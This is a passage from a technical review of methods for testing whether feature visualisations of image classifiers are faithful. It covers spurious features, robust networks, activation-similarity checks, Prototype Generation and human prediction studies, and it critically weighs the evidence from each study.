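$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij} = P^T_{ij}\,(1 - H^T_i)\; P^O_{ij}\,(1 - H^O_j)$$

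$P^T_{ij}$ is the share of images of texture $i$ that get the label $j$, and $P^O_{ij}$ is the share of all $j$ labels that come from texture $i$. The entropy $H^T_i$ measures how widely texture $i$'s labels are spread across classes, and $H^O_j$ measures how widely class $j$'s labels are spread across textures. A catch-all class gets a low score because its labels come from many textures.

The researchers then used the score to label the texture in each ImageNet validation photograph. They compared the classifier's probabilities for the photograph with its typical response to each texture and picked the closest match. Accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher, and confidence up to 40 points higher, when the photograph had the most common texture for its class.

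This second result is much weaker evidence, because the texture labels are derived from the classifier's outputs. If the classifier mistakes a zebra for a window screen, its probabilities resemble those for grids, so the method will tend to label the texture "grid" rather than "striped". Photographs with an unusual texture label will then include many errors, largely because of how the labels are assigned. Ten graduate students checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 61% of them, where guessing would give 25%, so the labels describe the visible texture to some extent. But the accuracy gap is not a reliable measure of how much the classifier depends on texture.

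### Small sets of pixels that keep the prediction

Evidence can be even less recognisable than texture. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for a *sufficient input subset*, the smallest set of pixels in a photograph that keeps the classifier's confidence above a threshold when all the others are replaced with a neutral value. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their program masks each remaining pixel in turn, permanently removes the one whose masking lowers confidence least, and repeats, so that the most important pixels are left at the end.

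A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from a selected 5% of their pixels, about 51 per image, and 95.2% from the full photographs. It was slightly more confident on average with the selected pixels than with the full photographs. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the images from the selected pixels got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%.

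On ImageNet, an Inception network needed only 9% of a photograph's pixels, on average, to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda, they included bamboo.

A search selected these subsets, so they could be quirks of one network, much like fooling images. Transfer tests give this some support, since only 25.8% of the ResNet-18's subsets worked for a second ResNet-18 with a different random start. But when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels of the training photographs, the networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of test photographs. The researchers conclude that the pixels contain real statistical signals that different networks can learn.

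This conclusion may be somewhat too strong, because a trained classifier chose which pixels to keep. The positions of the pixels it chose to support "ship" might reveal the label even if their colours don't. Networks trained on random pixels still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, so at least part of the signal doesn't depend on the classifier's selection.

Carter and colleagues say that an explanation designed to match human expectations could mislead people about such a classifier. A visualisation full of fur may be faithful to the classifier without showing a dog. The tester should then report that it shows a texture the classifier responds to.

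### Spurious features in visualisations

Masking may reveal that the evidence lies in something other than the target object. Despraz and colleagues found several similar cases in their synthesised images. Their images for "crib" and "cradle" contained babies, and those for "harmonica" included arms and fingers. Human fingers also appeared in the images for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. The images for "miniskirt" showed bare legs, and those for "muzzle" showed dogs' faces.

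The researchers generated each image in two ways. In one version, the generator network started untrained, with random weights. In the other, it had first learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs of dogs. The spurious features appeared more clearly with the second generator. Dog photographs contain few cribs or harmonicas, so the babies and the musicians' hands probably came from the classifier. The muzzle's origin is more doubtful because a generator trained on dogs could easily supply a dog's face, so the untrained generator's images are better evidence there. The researchers picked these examples by eye from 1,000 classes, so they don't show how common the problem is.

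Singla and Feizi provide a more systematic list, separating spurious features from *core* ones, which are always part of the object. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five features in the classifier's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's logit on average. Five crowd workers then looked at the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, with the important regions highlighted, and decided whether the feature belonged to the main object. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were judged spurious.

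Carnemolla and colleagues used these labels to choose core and spurious classes. They then compared DEXTER's prompts with the bare class name and with two other kinds of prompt on those classes. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the resulting images to the target class.

| Prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5% | 41.2% |
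| Captions from DiffExplainer | 47.7% | 33.2% |
| DEXTER | 87.9% | 63.0% |

Describing the object did not help with the spurious classes, which fits the idea that the classifier needs something other than the object. For example, none of the five most important features for "dog sled" included a sled. DEXTER's advantage on the spurious classes is encouraging but uncertain, because the standard deviations between classes were 31 points for DEXTER and 39 for the bare name. The comparison also didn't test whether an image contained the feature that the crowd workers had labelled, so a high rate doesn't prove that DEXTER found the right cue.

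### Confirming a suspected feature on photographs

To confirm that a classifier uses bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, a tester can compare four groups of photographs. In this invented example, the numbers are mean hummingbird logits:

| | Feeder | No feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 12 | 9 |
| No hummingbird | 7 | 1 |

The feeder adds 3 when a bird is present and 6 when there is no bird, so the classifier uses both the bird and the feeder, and a feeder alone provides a good deal of evidence. If the feeder had added nothing in either case, its presence in the visualisation would be misleading.

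Photographs with feeders may differ in other ways, such as showing gardens in the background more often. Editing the feeder out of a photograph keeps everything else the same, though the edit can leave traces. A useful control is to edit something of similar size, such as a flowerpot, out of the same photograph and check that the logit hardly changes.

Singla and Feizi similarly tested suspected features by adding noise to them in real photographs. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the selected photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. A picture of rippling water would therefore be a reasonably faithful visualisation of "drake" for this network. In 34 of the 93 classes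 with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy considerably more than noise on some core feature.

Sorting thousands of photographs by hand is slow, so a tester may train a small classifier, or *probe*, to detect the suspected feature from a network's internal activations. But the probe may respond to something that often appears with the feature. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object, then trained a second set using only photographs that the first probes had wrongly accepted, none of which contained the object. The second set still detected the object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes. A "feeder" probe might therefore sort photographs largely by whether they show a garden, so someone should check a sample of its answers by eye.

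Language-model agents can now carry out the whole procedure. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that can retrieve a classifier's highest-scoring photographs, generate or edit images, and read their scores. SAIA proposes a feature that the classifier may rely on and tests it. It then writes prompts for two new sets of images, both showing the target object but only one including the suspected feature. If the classifier's scores don't separate the two sets well enough, SAIA revises its explanation and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

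In existing systems, SAIA found that CLIP's response to "teacher" depends on a classroom background, and that YOLOv8, which locates objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers also tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers whose dependencies they had built in, and its explanations predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of agents that didn't test their own conclusions.

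SAIA found both features in only one of five cases where the classifier accepted either of two, probably because it stopped after finding one. It found both in four of five cases where the classifier needed them together. It was also less accurate on dependencies that would be unusual in real life, which the researchers attribute partly to the language model's bias towards typical associations. Its final check uses generated images, and an image generator prompted for a teacher outside a classroom may change the clothes and pose as well as the background. A surprising finding therefore still needs confirmation on photographs.

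### Images from adversarially trained classifiers

Some classifiers give recognisable images with almost no image prior. They are *adversarially trained*, or *robust*, which means that training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to handle the worst small change to each photograph instead of the photograph itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

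Here $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the training loss, $y$ is the correct class, and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\varepsilon$.

A simple example shows how robust training affects visualisations. Suppose two features separate cats from dogs. One is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other is a faint pattern that is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. An attacker who can change either feature by up to 0.5 can reverse the faint pattern in every photograph, but can't reverse the first feature. Robust training therefore gives the faint pattern almost no weight. Adding the pattern no longer raises the score much, so the search has to make large changes that people can see.

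Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, 2019) compared robust and ordinary ResNet-50 networks by synthesising images that maximised single features in the second-to-last layer, without any penalty or random transformation. The ordinary network's images usually looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. In the robust network, maximising a given feature produced the same recognisable content, such as stripes, from different starting images, and the photographs that activated the feature most also contained that content. This agreement with photographs is better evidence of faithfulness than recognisability alone.

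In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same approach to make class images, but started the search from a random draw from a bell curve fitted to photographs of the target class instead of from plain noise. This starting point already contains typical colours and a rough layout. The images got a better Inception Score than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time (259.0 against 233.1), but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). The researchers attribute the high Inception Score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the Inception classifier and so get high confidence from it.

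A clear picture made with a robust network may not explain an ordinary one, because robust training discourages features that ordinary networks use. The robust ImageNet network that produced these images was only 45% accurate, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, so the two must classify many photographs differently. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) shows that the choice of classifier affects the image even with a strong image prior. When an ordinary and a robust classifier guided the same diffusion model from the same random start towards the same class, the images differed.

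Robust networks can also rely on spurious evidence. Carter and colleagues found that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier could make its prediction from small subsets of pixels that were meaningless to people. Santurkar and colleagues' robust horse and zebra classifier apparently relied on the background. The 160 spurious features in Salient ImageNet also came from a robust ResNet-50.

Singla and Feizi's procedure is a sound way to study an ordinary network with a robust one. They used the robust network only to find candidate features, because its features are easier for people to name, and then measured each feature's effect on the ordinary network with real photographs. The drake result came from those measurements. A clear picture of water from the robust network could not have established that the ordinary ResNet-50 also depended on water.

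## Comparing internal activations with those of real photographs

Testers can mask, blur or shuffle an image and measure how its class score changes. They can also leave the image unaltered and check whether, for example, a synthesised bee activates the same units in the source classifier as photographs of bees. If it doesn't, the image may get its high bee score through internal processing that photographs never trigger. It is then hard to see how the image could explain what the classifier does with photographs.

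Geirhos and colleagues proposed this check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that deliberately manipulating a network can make its visualisations misleading with almost no loss of accuracy, even if the network is adversarially trained. They then asked whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

### The layer-by-layer check

The check has four steps.

1. Collect photographs of the target class and of other classes, and leave out any that the classifier gets wrong.
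2. Run the photographs and the synthesised images through the classifier, and record the activation of every unit in every layer.
3. In each layer, measure the similarity between pairs of photographs of the same class, between pairs of photographs of different classes, and between synthesised images and photographs of their target class. Average each kind of pair.
4. Rescale the results so that 1 is the same-class similarity and 0 is the different-class similarity.

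The similarity measure is *Spearman's rank correlation*. For each image, the program ranks a layer's units from the least to the most active, and then correlates the two sets of ranks. Suppose a layer has five units, and one bee photograph ranks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 while another ranks them 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. If no units tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of unit $i$ and $n$ is the number of units. Here it is $1 - 24/120$, or 0.8. A synthesised image that ranks the units 2, 5, 1, 3, 4 has a correlation of −0.2 with the first photograph, so it activates largely different units.

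The rescaled score for a layer is

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Layer | Same class | Different classes | Synthesised image and photographs | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Late | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.7 |

The raw correlation of 0.26 in the early layer is no higher than that between unrelated photographs. The rescaling removes this shared similarity, but it also magnifies errors wherever the two baselines are close together. An error of 0.02 in the synthesised image's correlation would move the early score by 0.5 and the late one by 0.05. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01. A tester should also publish the raw correlations next to the rescaled ones.

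Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the activations, so it doesn't measure differences in their size. If a synthesised image activates every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph does, the correlation between the two is still 1. A distance between the activations themselves would show the difference, so both measures are worth reporting.

### The result on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, using class images made with the standard Fourier method. Comparing everything would have taken about 1,800 years, because the network has 138 layers and sub-layers and the largest has 802,816 values. So they picked 10 ImageNet classes at random, made 10 images for each, and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs.

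The rescaled score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that activations for a cat visualisation resembled those for cat photographs about as much as activations for photographs of flowers or pizza did. The score rose only in the last third of the network. Two other similarity measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, led to the same conclusion.

A low score in the earliest layers isn't necessarily a fault, since a drawing can show a cat even though its edges and colours differ from those of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but object that the score was also low in middle layers, where earlier work had found units that respond to parts of objects. If the image shows a cat's ears and paws, the units for ears and paws should respond to it.

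The rise in similarity in the last layers is limited evidence that the synthesised images show the class. The search maximises a logit that the network computes from these layers, so some of their units have to respond as they do to photographs of the class. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in a late layer can still come from different activations in earlier layers.

To test whether any unusual image would fail, the researchers recomputed the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has newly gathered photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. NINCO has only photographs of objects from outside those classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class were still much more alike than a visualisation and a photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. The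 researchers conclude that an ordinary change in the kind of photograph can't explain why the visualisations fail.

This control is useful but indirect, because it compares unusual photographs with one another, while the check compares visualisations with photographs, which are a different kind of image. Comparing paintings or sketches of cats with cat photographs would be a closer test. If sketches also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be much weaker evidence against class visualisation in particular.

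The experiment also covers one network, one method and 10 classes. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks may give different results.

### Passing without being faithful

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy visualisation. Their example is a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One unit in this network responds to the grass but not the cow. If the visualisation for this unit shows a realistic cow on grass, the activations it produces will match those for the photographs in successive layers. The visualisation then passes the check, and a viewer wrongly concludes that the unit detects cows.

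The check misses this because it counts every unit in a layer equally, including units that have no effect on the class score. The cow activates the cow units in both the photograph and the visualisation, whether or not those units affect the class score.

For the same reason, a faithful image can get a low score. If the visualisation showed only grass, it would accurately show what the unit responds to, but the units for legs, horns and hide would stay inactive, and its correlation with cow photographs would fall. A picture of grass should still have more in common with photographs of cows on grass than photographs of pizza do, so this explanation fits a score of 0.5 better than the scores near 0 on Inception-V1.

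One possible improvement is to weight each unit by its contribution to the target logit, as Görgün and colleagues do with activations in one version of VITAL. An image of grass would then score only slightly lower for leaving out the cow. But the weights would come from an attribution method, which the tester would also have to trust.

### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative. They treat a class output as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. An ideal visualisation gives the images where $f$ is highest and lowest, and the value of $f$ for each. Most programs provide less, since an ordinary search finds a nearby peak and no minimum. They ask whether someone who knows the two images and their values can predict $f$ for a new image.

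One can always guess the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and this guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that, without strong assumptions about $f$, no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that images differ only in how yellow they are, from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, and that two classifiers both give "banana" a logit of 0 at $x = 0$ and 10 at $x = 1$. Classifier A stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 10. Classifier B climbs to 10 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. The visualisation is the same for both, a bright yellow image with a logit of 10. But for a half-yellow banana, A gives 0 and B gives 10. Anyone who predicts from the visualisation has to make the same prediction for both, so the prediction is wrong by at least 5 for one of them. (The flat stretches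 mean that other images tie for highest or lowest, but tilting them slightly would fix that and hardly change the error.)

Both functions only increase and are made of straight pieces, so a small neural network could compute either one exactly. This is how the proof extends from arbitrary functions to neural networks.

*Convex* functions are more restricted, because the graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This rules out B but leaves A and a classifier C that rises in a straight line from 0 to 10. At $x = 0.5$, A gives 0 and C gives 5, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 2.5, a quarter of the range, for one of them. At $x = 0.7$, A gives 4 and C gives 7, so we can't even tell from the visualisation whether the logit is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

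| What is known about the function | Error that no reading of the visualisation can rule out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range |
| It is a neural network | Half the range |
| It only rises or only falls | Half the range |
| It is convex | At least a quarter of the range |
| It is a straight line with one input | None |
| It is constant | None |

A known limit on how steeply the function can change helps only if it is tight. In the banana example, the average slope is 10 and the steepest slope in A or B is 20, so a guarantee that the slope never exceeds 20 rules out neither, while a guarantee of 12 would rule out both.

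With two or more pixels, even a weighted sum can be ambiguous. Let each pixel range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare $f = 10x_1$ with $f = 10(1 - x_2)$. Both reach their maximum of 10 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, though other images tie with these. But the functions depend on different pixels, so when both pixels are white, the first gives 10 and the second gives 0.

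A penalty solves the problem in this case. If the search also penalises the squared distance from mid-grey strongly enough to keep the pixels within their range, the best image for the first function changes only the first pixel, and the best image for the second changes only the second. For the same reason, Simonyan and colleagues' penalty turns the visualisation of a linear classifier into a picture of its weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention that such regularisation could make prediction reliable for weighted sums, but the penalty does not guarantee this for a deep network.

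### Worst cases and trained networks

These results concern the worst case. For every function, there is another with the same visualisation that behaves very differently for some input, but training might rarely produce such pairs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could learn. The frequency probably depends on the training data.

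One row of the paper's results covers networks that have learned from data, but in the proof the researchers choose a convenient set of training data for each function. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training on ImageNet produces a classifier whose peak is misleading.

The theorems also cover errors on every possible image, including static, while a tester usually cares only about photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all images. A visualisation could be a good guide to a classifier's response to photographs but not to static, or the reverse, so the theorems don't settle whether visualisations are a good guide to photographs.

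People can predict some units' responses from visualisations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's interpretation of the images may happen to be right for the unit being tested. The same interpretation would be wrong for another unit with the same visualisation, and the person cannot know in advance which kind of unit it is.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and the researchers tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started searches from photographs that activated each unit strongly and measured the angle between successive gradients. For a perfectly linear unit, the gradient always points the same way, so the angle is zero. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability. But a second measure,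 how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02 with interpretability. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the result evidently depends a lot on the choice of measure.

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply that ordinary accuracy tests have the same weakness, since two classifiers can give identical answers on a test set and still differ on some future photograph. They are right that accuracy tests can't guarantee how a classifier will behave on every possible input. But testing a classifier on a random sample of photographs lets us estimate how often it will be right on similar photographs. We can't estimate this from a single peak, because the search didn't sample it from the photographs of interest.

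### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow also dispute the result of the layer-by-layer check. They argue that better visualisations do produce natural activations, and they call the images from their method *prototypes*.

Their program starts from random pixels and first adjusts them until the classifier assigns all classes about equal probability. It then raises the target class's logit over 512 steps, adjusting pixels directly rather than waves. A penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels, and the program randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the image.

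They made prototypes for 11 ImageNet classes from ResNet-18 and Inception-V1. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and measured how close the prototype's activations were to this average in every layer. They then compared individual photographs of the class and of other classes with the same average. They measured closeness with Spearman correlation and *L1 distance*, which adds up the absolute differences between activations and so takes their size into account.

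| | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the class average, over all layers: | | |
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where prototypes are closer than photographs of the class: | | |
| By Spearman correlation | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
| By L1 distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |

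On average, the prototypes were closer to the class average than real photographs were. Rescaling the ResNet-18 averages gives $(0.54 - 0.41)/(0.50 - 0.41)$, or about 1.4. Images from Lucent, a public program for the Fourier method, scored much lower on the same network. Its images for mosquito net, Alaskan malamute and flute scored 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, all below the average for photographs of other classes. The prototypes for these classes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54.

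These results answer part of the criticism, because they show that a fairly weak image prior can be enough to stop activation maximisation from producing the unnatural activations found on Inception-V1. But the test is in some ways easier to pass than the original.

Most importantly, Tagade and Rumbelow compare each prototype with an average, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images. Comparing with an average gives a typical image an advantage over any real photograph. Suppose that each photograph's activations combine a part shared by the whole class with an unrelated part of its own that varies just as much. Two photographs would then have a correlation of 0.5, and a photograph would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the average of many. An image with only the shared part would have a correlation of almost 1 with that average, because it lacks everything particular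 to a single scene. A rescaled score above 1 therefore means that an image is more typical than a photograph, not that it is more faithful. Such an image would also have an advantage in the original test, since its correlation with each photograph would be about 0.71 rather than 0.5.

Tagade and Rumbelow also used this measure to choose the settings for generating their images. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting, and kept the one whose goldfish prototype had the highest Spearman similarity to goldfish photographs. The circularity is mild, because they tuned the settings on a single class and network, goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the results carried over to a second network. But a high score is still less surprising from a method tuned to achieve it.

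Their written conclusion is also stronger than the measurement supports. They define a prototype as closer to the class average than any individual photograph, but in the figures they compare it with the average result for photographs. Some photographs may well have been closer than the prototype, even in the layers they count as successes.

They blame the Fourier method's unrepresentative images on its search over waves, but they also changed the penalty, the starting point and the transformations. *Feature Accentuation*, a later method described below, recommends searching over waves and still reports very natural activations, so searching over waves is probably not the cause on its own.

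The paper goes on to use two prototypes to predict how ResNet-18 handles photographs, which is a more direct test of what visualisations are for. The prototype for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so the researchers predicted that the network would recognise gowns less reliably on darker-skinned people. Its accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. With the stated 50 photographs in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. (Also, 72.5% of 50 isn't a whole number, so at least one group must have had a different size.)

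The second prediction held up better. The "mortarboard" prototype had a much fainter face than the gown prototype, so the researchers expected the network to mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. Adding a face lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 70.5% and raised the mean probability of "academic gown" from 0.05 to 0.25, although none of the photographs showed a gown. This is decent evidence that the face in the gown prototype was faithful. It is stronger evidence than the activation scores, because the prediction could have failed on photographs that weren't used to make the prototype.

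Tagade and Rumbelow say they don't address deliberate manipulation, but a high similarity score is still only a necessary condition.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) used the check on another kind of visualisation. The program starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever in it raises the target logit, while a penalty keeps the activations in one layer close to those for the original photograph:

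$$\max_x \; S_c(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert$$

Here $h$ gives the activations of the chosen layer, and $\tau$ is a random transformation that the program applies to both images. The researchers measured similarity as the Pearson correlation between two images' activations, averaged over image pairs and layers.

Conventional visualisations did badly again, which supports the original finding. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than the photographs did with one another. The researchers call such images "supernatural", but the correlation may again be higher because they are more typical than real photographs.

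Without the penalty, the images became more like conventional visualisations and their scores fell. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers. A moderate penalty gave the best overall results.

In the extreme case, where $\lambda$ is so large that the program can't change anything, the output is the original photograph. An unaltered photograph of the class passes the check, but it reveals nothing about what the classifier relies on. A tester should therefore report the starting photograph's score next to the finished image's, and judge the program only by the difference.

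A natural-looking result can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed substantially, even though the iguana strongly suppressed the school bus logit. A viewer might conclude that the classifier had detected something bus-like in the animal. To prevent this, the researchers show the changes only where an attribution map marks the original photograph as important for the class. They also warn that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious feature may require moving further from the photograph than the penalty allows.

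### Where the images land in the last layers

Görgün and colleagues compared only the activations of the penultimate layer, which the network turns directly into logits. They used t-SNE to plot these activations in two dimensions for training photographs and synthesised images of the same five dog breeds. t-SNE tries to keep images with similar activations close together.

The photographs formed five separate clusters, one per breed. Images from the Fourier-based methods collapsed onto a single point, away from all the photographs. DeepInversion images landed in the correct clusters, although the researchers found it hard to see a dog in them. VITAL images landed at the centres of the clusters. The plots for other networks showed a similar trend.

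The position of the VITAL images follows almost directly from the method. On ResNet-50, an image that perfectly matched its 50 reference photographs would be exactly at their centre, which should be close to the centre of the whole breed. The plot confirms that the search reached its objective, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on what the images depict, because a method optimised to match activations would pass this test either way.

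DeepInversion had no photographs of the five breeds to match, so its result is somewhat more informative. But its search raised the target class's score, which the network computes from these same activations, so this method too partly ensures that its images land near the right cluster. People could hardly see a dog in these images, which is a good reason not to treat landing near the right cluster as proof that a picture is recognisable.

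The collapse of the Fourier images is the least circular finding, because nothing in their objective required it. It is consistent with ResNet-50 assigning only about a fifth of such images to the right class. However, t-SNE distorts distances, so the gaps between its clusters are not reliable. Measuring the distance from each image to the photographs of its class in the layer's full activations, rather than in the t-SNE projection, would show how far apart they are.

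*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives a more extreme example of an image whose activations match the target's but whose content doesn't. The researchers started with a white canvas and changed a small number of pixels until an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, produced a list very similar to the target image's. The result didn't look like the target to a person.

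They then gradually blended these images with real photographs of the target. The similarity often dropped sharply as soon as blending began and recovered only once the photograph dominated. If the nearly blank image had contained a faint version of the photograph's content, blending should have steadily strengthened it, so the drop suggests that the network produces similar outputs for the two images in different ways. A tester could blend a class visualisation with a photograph in the same way and track the target logit. The tester would also need to blend two photographs of bees for comparison, because blending any two pictures can spoil both.

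For methods that match activations, the layer-by-layer check would be fairer on layers that the search did not try to match. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 was enough to produce good images. A tester could make images this way, then compare their middle-block activations with those of photographs from outside the reference set. The layers aren't independent, so matching the outer blocks would automatically produce some similarity in the middle ones. But low similarity there would show that the image reaches the right final activations through unusual intermediate ones, which a test on the matched layers could easily miss.

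## Tests with people and with planted features

A synthesised image may mean nothing to people even if it produces activations that match those of photographs. Testers have to ask people to find out, and how useful the answers are depends heavily on the question.

### Four questions, from easiest to hardest

| Task | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the image against a given class name | "How well does this show a bee, from 1 to 5?" | The image is compatible with the name |
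| Match the image to photographs | "How well does this fit these photographs?" | The image shares visible features with them |
| Name the image without a hint | "What is this?" | People recognise the class |
| Predict the network's response | "Which of these two photographs will score higher?" | The image carries information about the network |

Rating, matching and naming tasks test whether people recognise something. Only prediction tasks directly test faithfulness, because a faithful image should help people predict how the classifier will respond to photographs.

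When viewers are told the class name and asked to rate how well an image matches it, their ratings tend to be too high. They look for anything that fits the name, such as the red stitching in the evolved image of a baseball, which is much easier than recognising a baseball unprompted. Many of the evolved fooling images would probably get fairly good ratings this way.

A tester who wants ratings anyway can show the same image to other viewers under a wrong name. Suppose a bee image averages 4.1 out of 5 as "bee" and 3.5 as "pineapple". Only the 0.6-point difference is evidence that the image looks like a bee, and the rest of the score reflects generous viewers or an attractive picture.

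### Ratings and free naming

Görgün and colleagues gave 58 volunteers three of these tasks. In one, participants saw a class name and rated images for ten classes on a scale of 1 to 5. In another, they rated how well images made for a unit inside the network matched photographs that strongly activated it. In the hardest, they described nine class images in their own words. For each class in this last task, one group saw VITAL's image, another DeepInversion's and another MACO's, so nobody could learn the answer from a clearer picture of the same class.

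The researchers used a language model to convert each description and the true class name into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. Its 5th percentile was about 0.5, against 0.25 for the others. VITAL also scored much higher than the other methods on both rating tasks.

The naming result is the most convincing of the three because the participants had no label to confirm. However, a text similarity of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. "Coffee" is a good answer for an image of espresso, and "dog" is a partial answer for a Maltese dog, but their scores depend on how similar those words are to the class names in the language model. Two useful baselines would be the similarity for people's descriptions of real photographs and the similarity between descriptions and randomly chosen wrong classes. Because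 VITAL uses photographs of the class, people's success at naming its images is also weak evidence about what the classifier relies on.

Zhou and colleagues removed another source of bias by hiding which method had made each image. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images for each of 100 randomly chosen features inside a network. These raters described what the images in each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers' own diffusion method got the highest ratings from both the people and the AI models. The researchers also measured how much the descriptions varied, which is a useful check on vague images. But raters can also agree about content that the diffusion model supplied.

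In their image study, Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs on which a heatmap marked the regions the classifier attended to. The workers said whether the similarity was perceptual (shape, texture or colour) or conceptual (meaning or context), or whether there was none. They reported conceptual similarity more often for DEXTER and perceptual similarity more often for DiffExplainer, and they answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.032$).

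This is closer to a test of faithfulness than a rating against a class name, since the heatmaps come from the classifier's behaviour on photographs. But a heatmap shows which regions of a photograph influenced the classifier's output, not which features in those regions mattered. If it highlights a dog's back, a picture of fur and a picture of a whole dog could both seem similar to the highlighted region.

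### Predicting the response to photographs

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the improvement in people's predictions:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well reference images help people predict what activates channels in the intermediate layers of Inception-V1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and tried to pick the first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either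 made with the standard Fourier method or real photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. With no reference images they did little better than guessing, so the synthesised images helped, though less than the photographs. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt surer of their correct answers.

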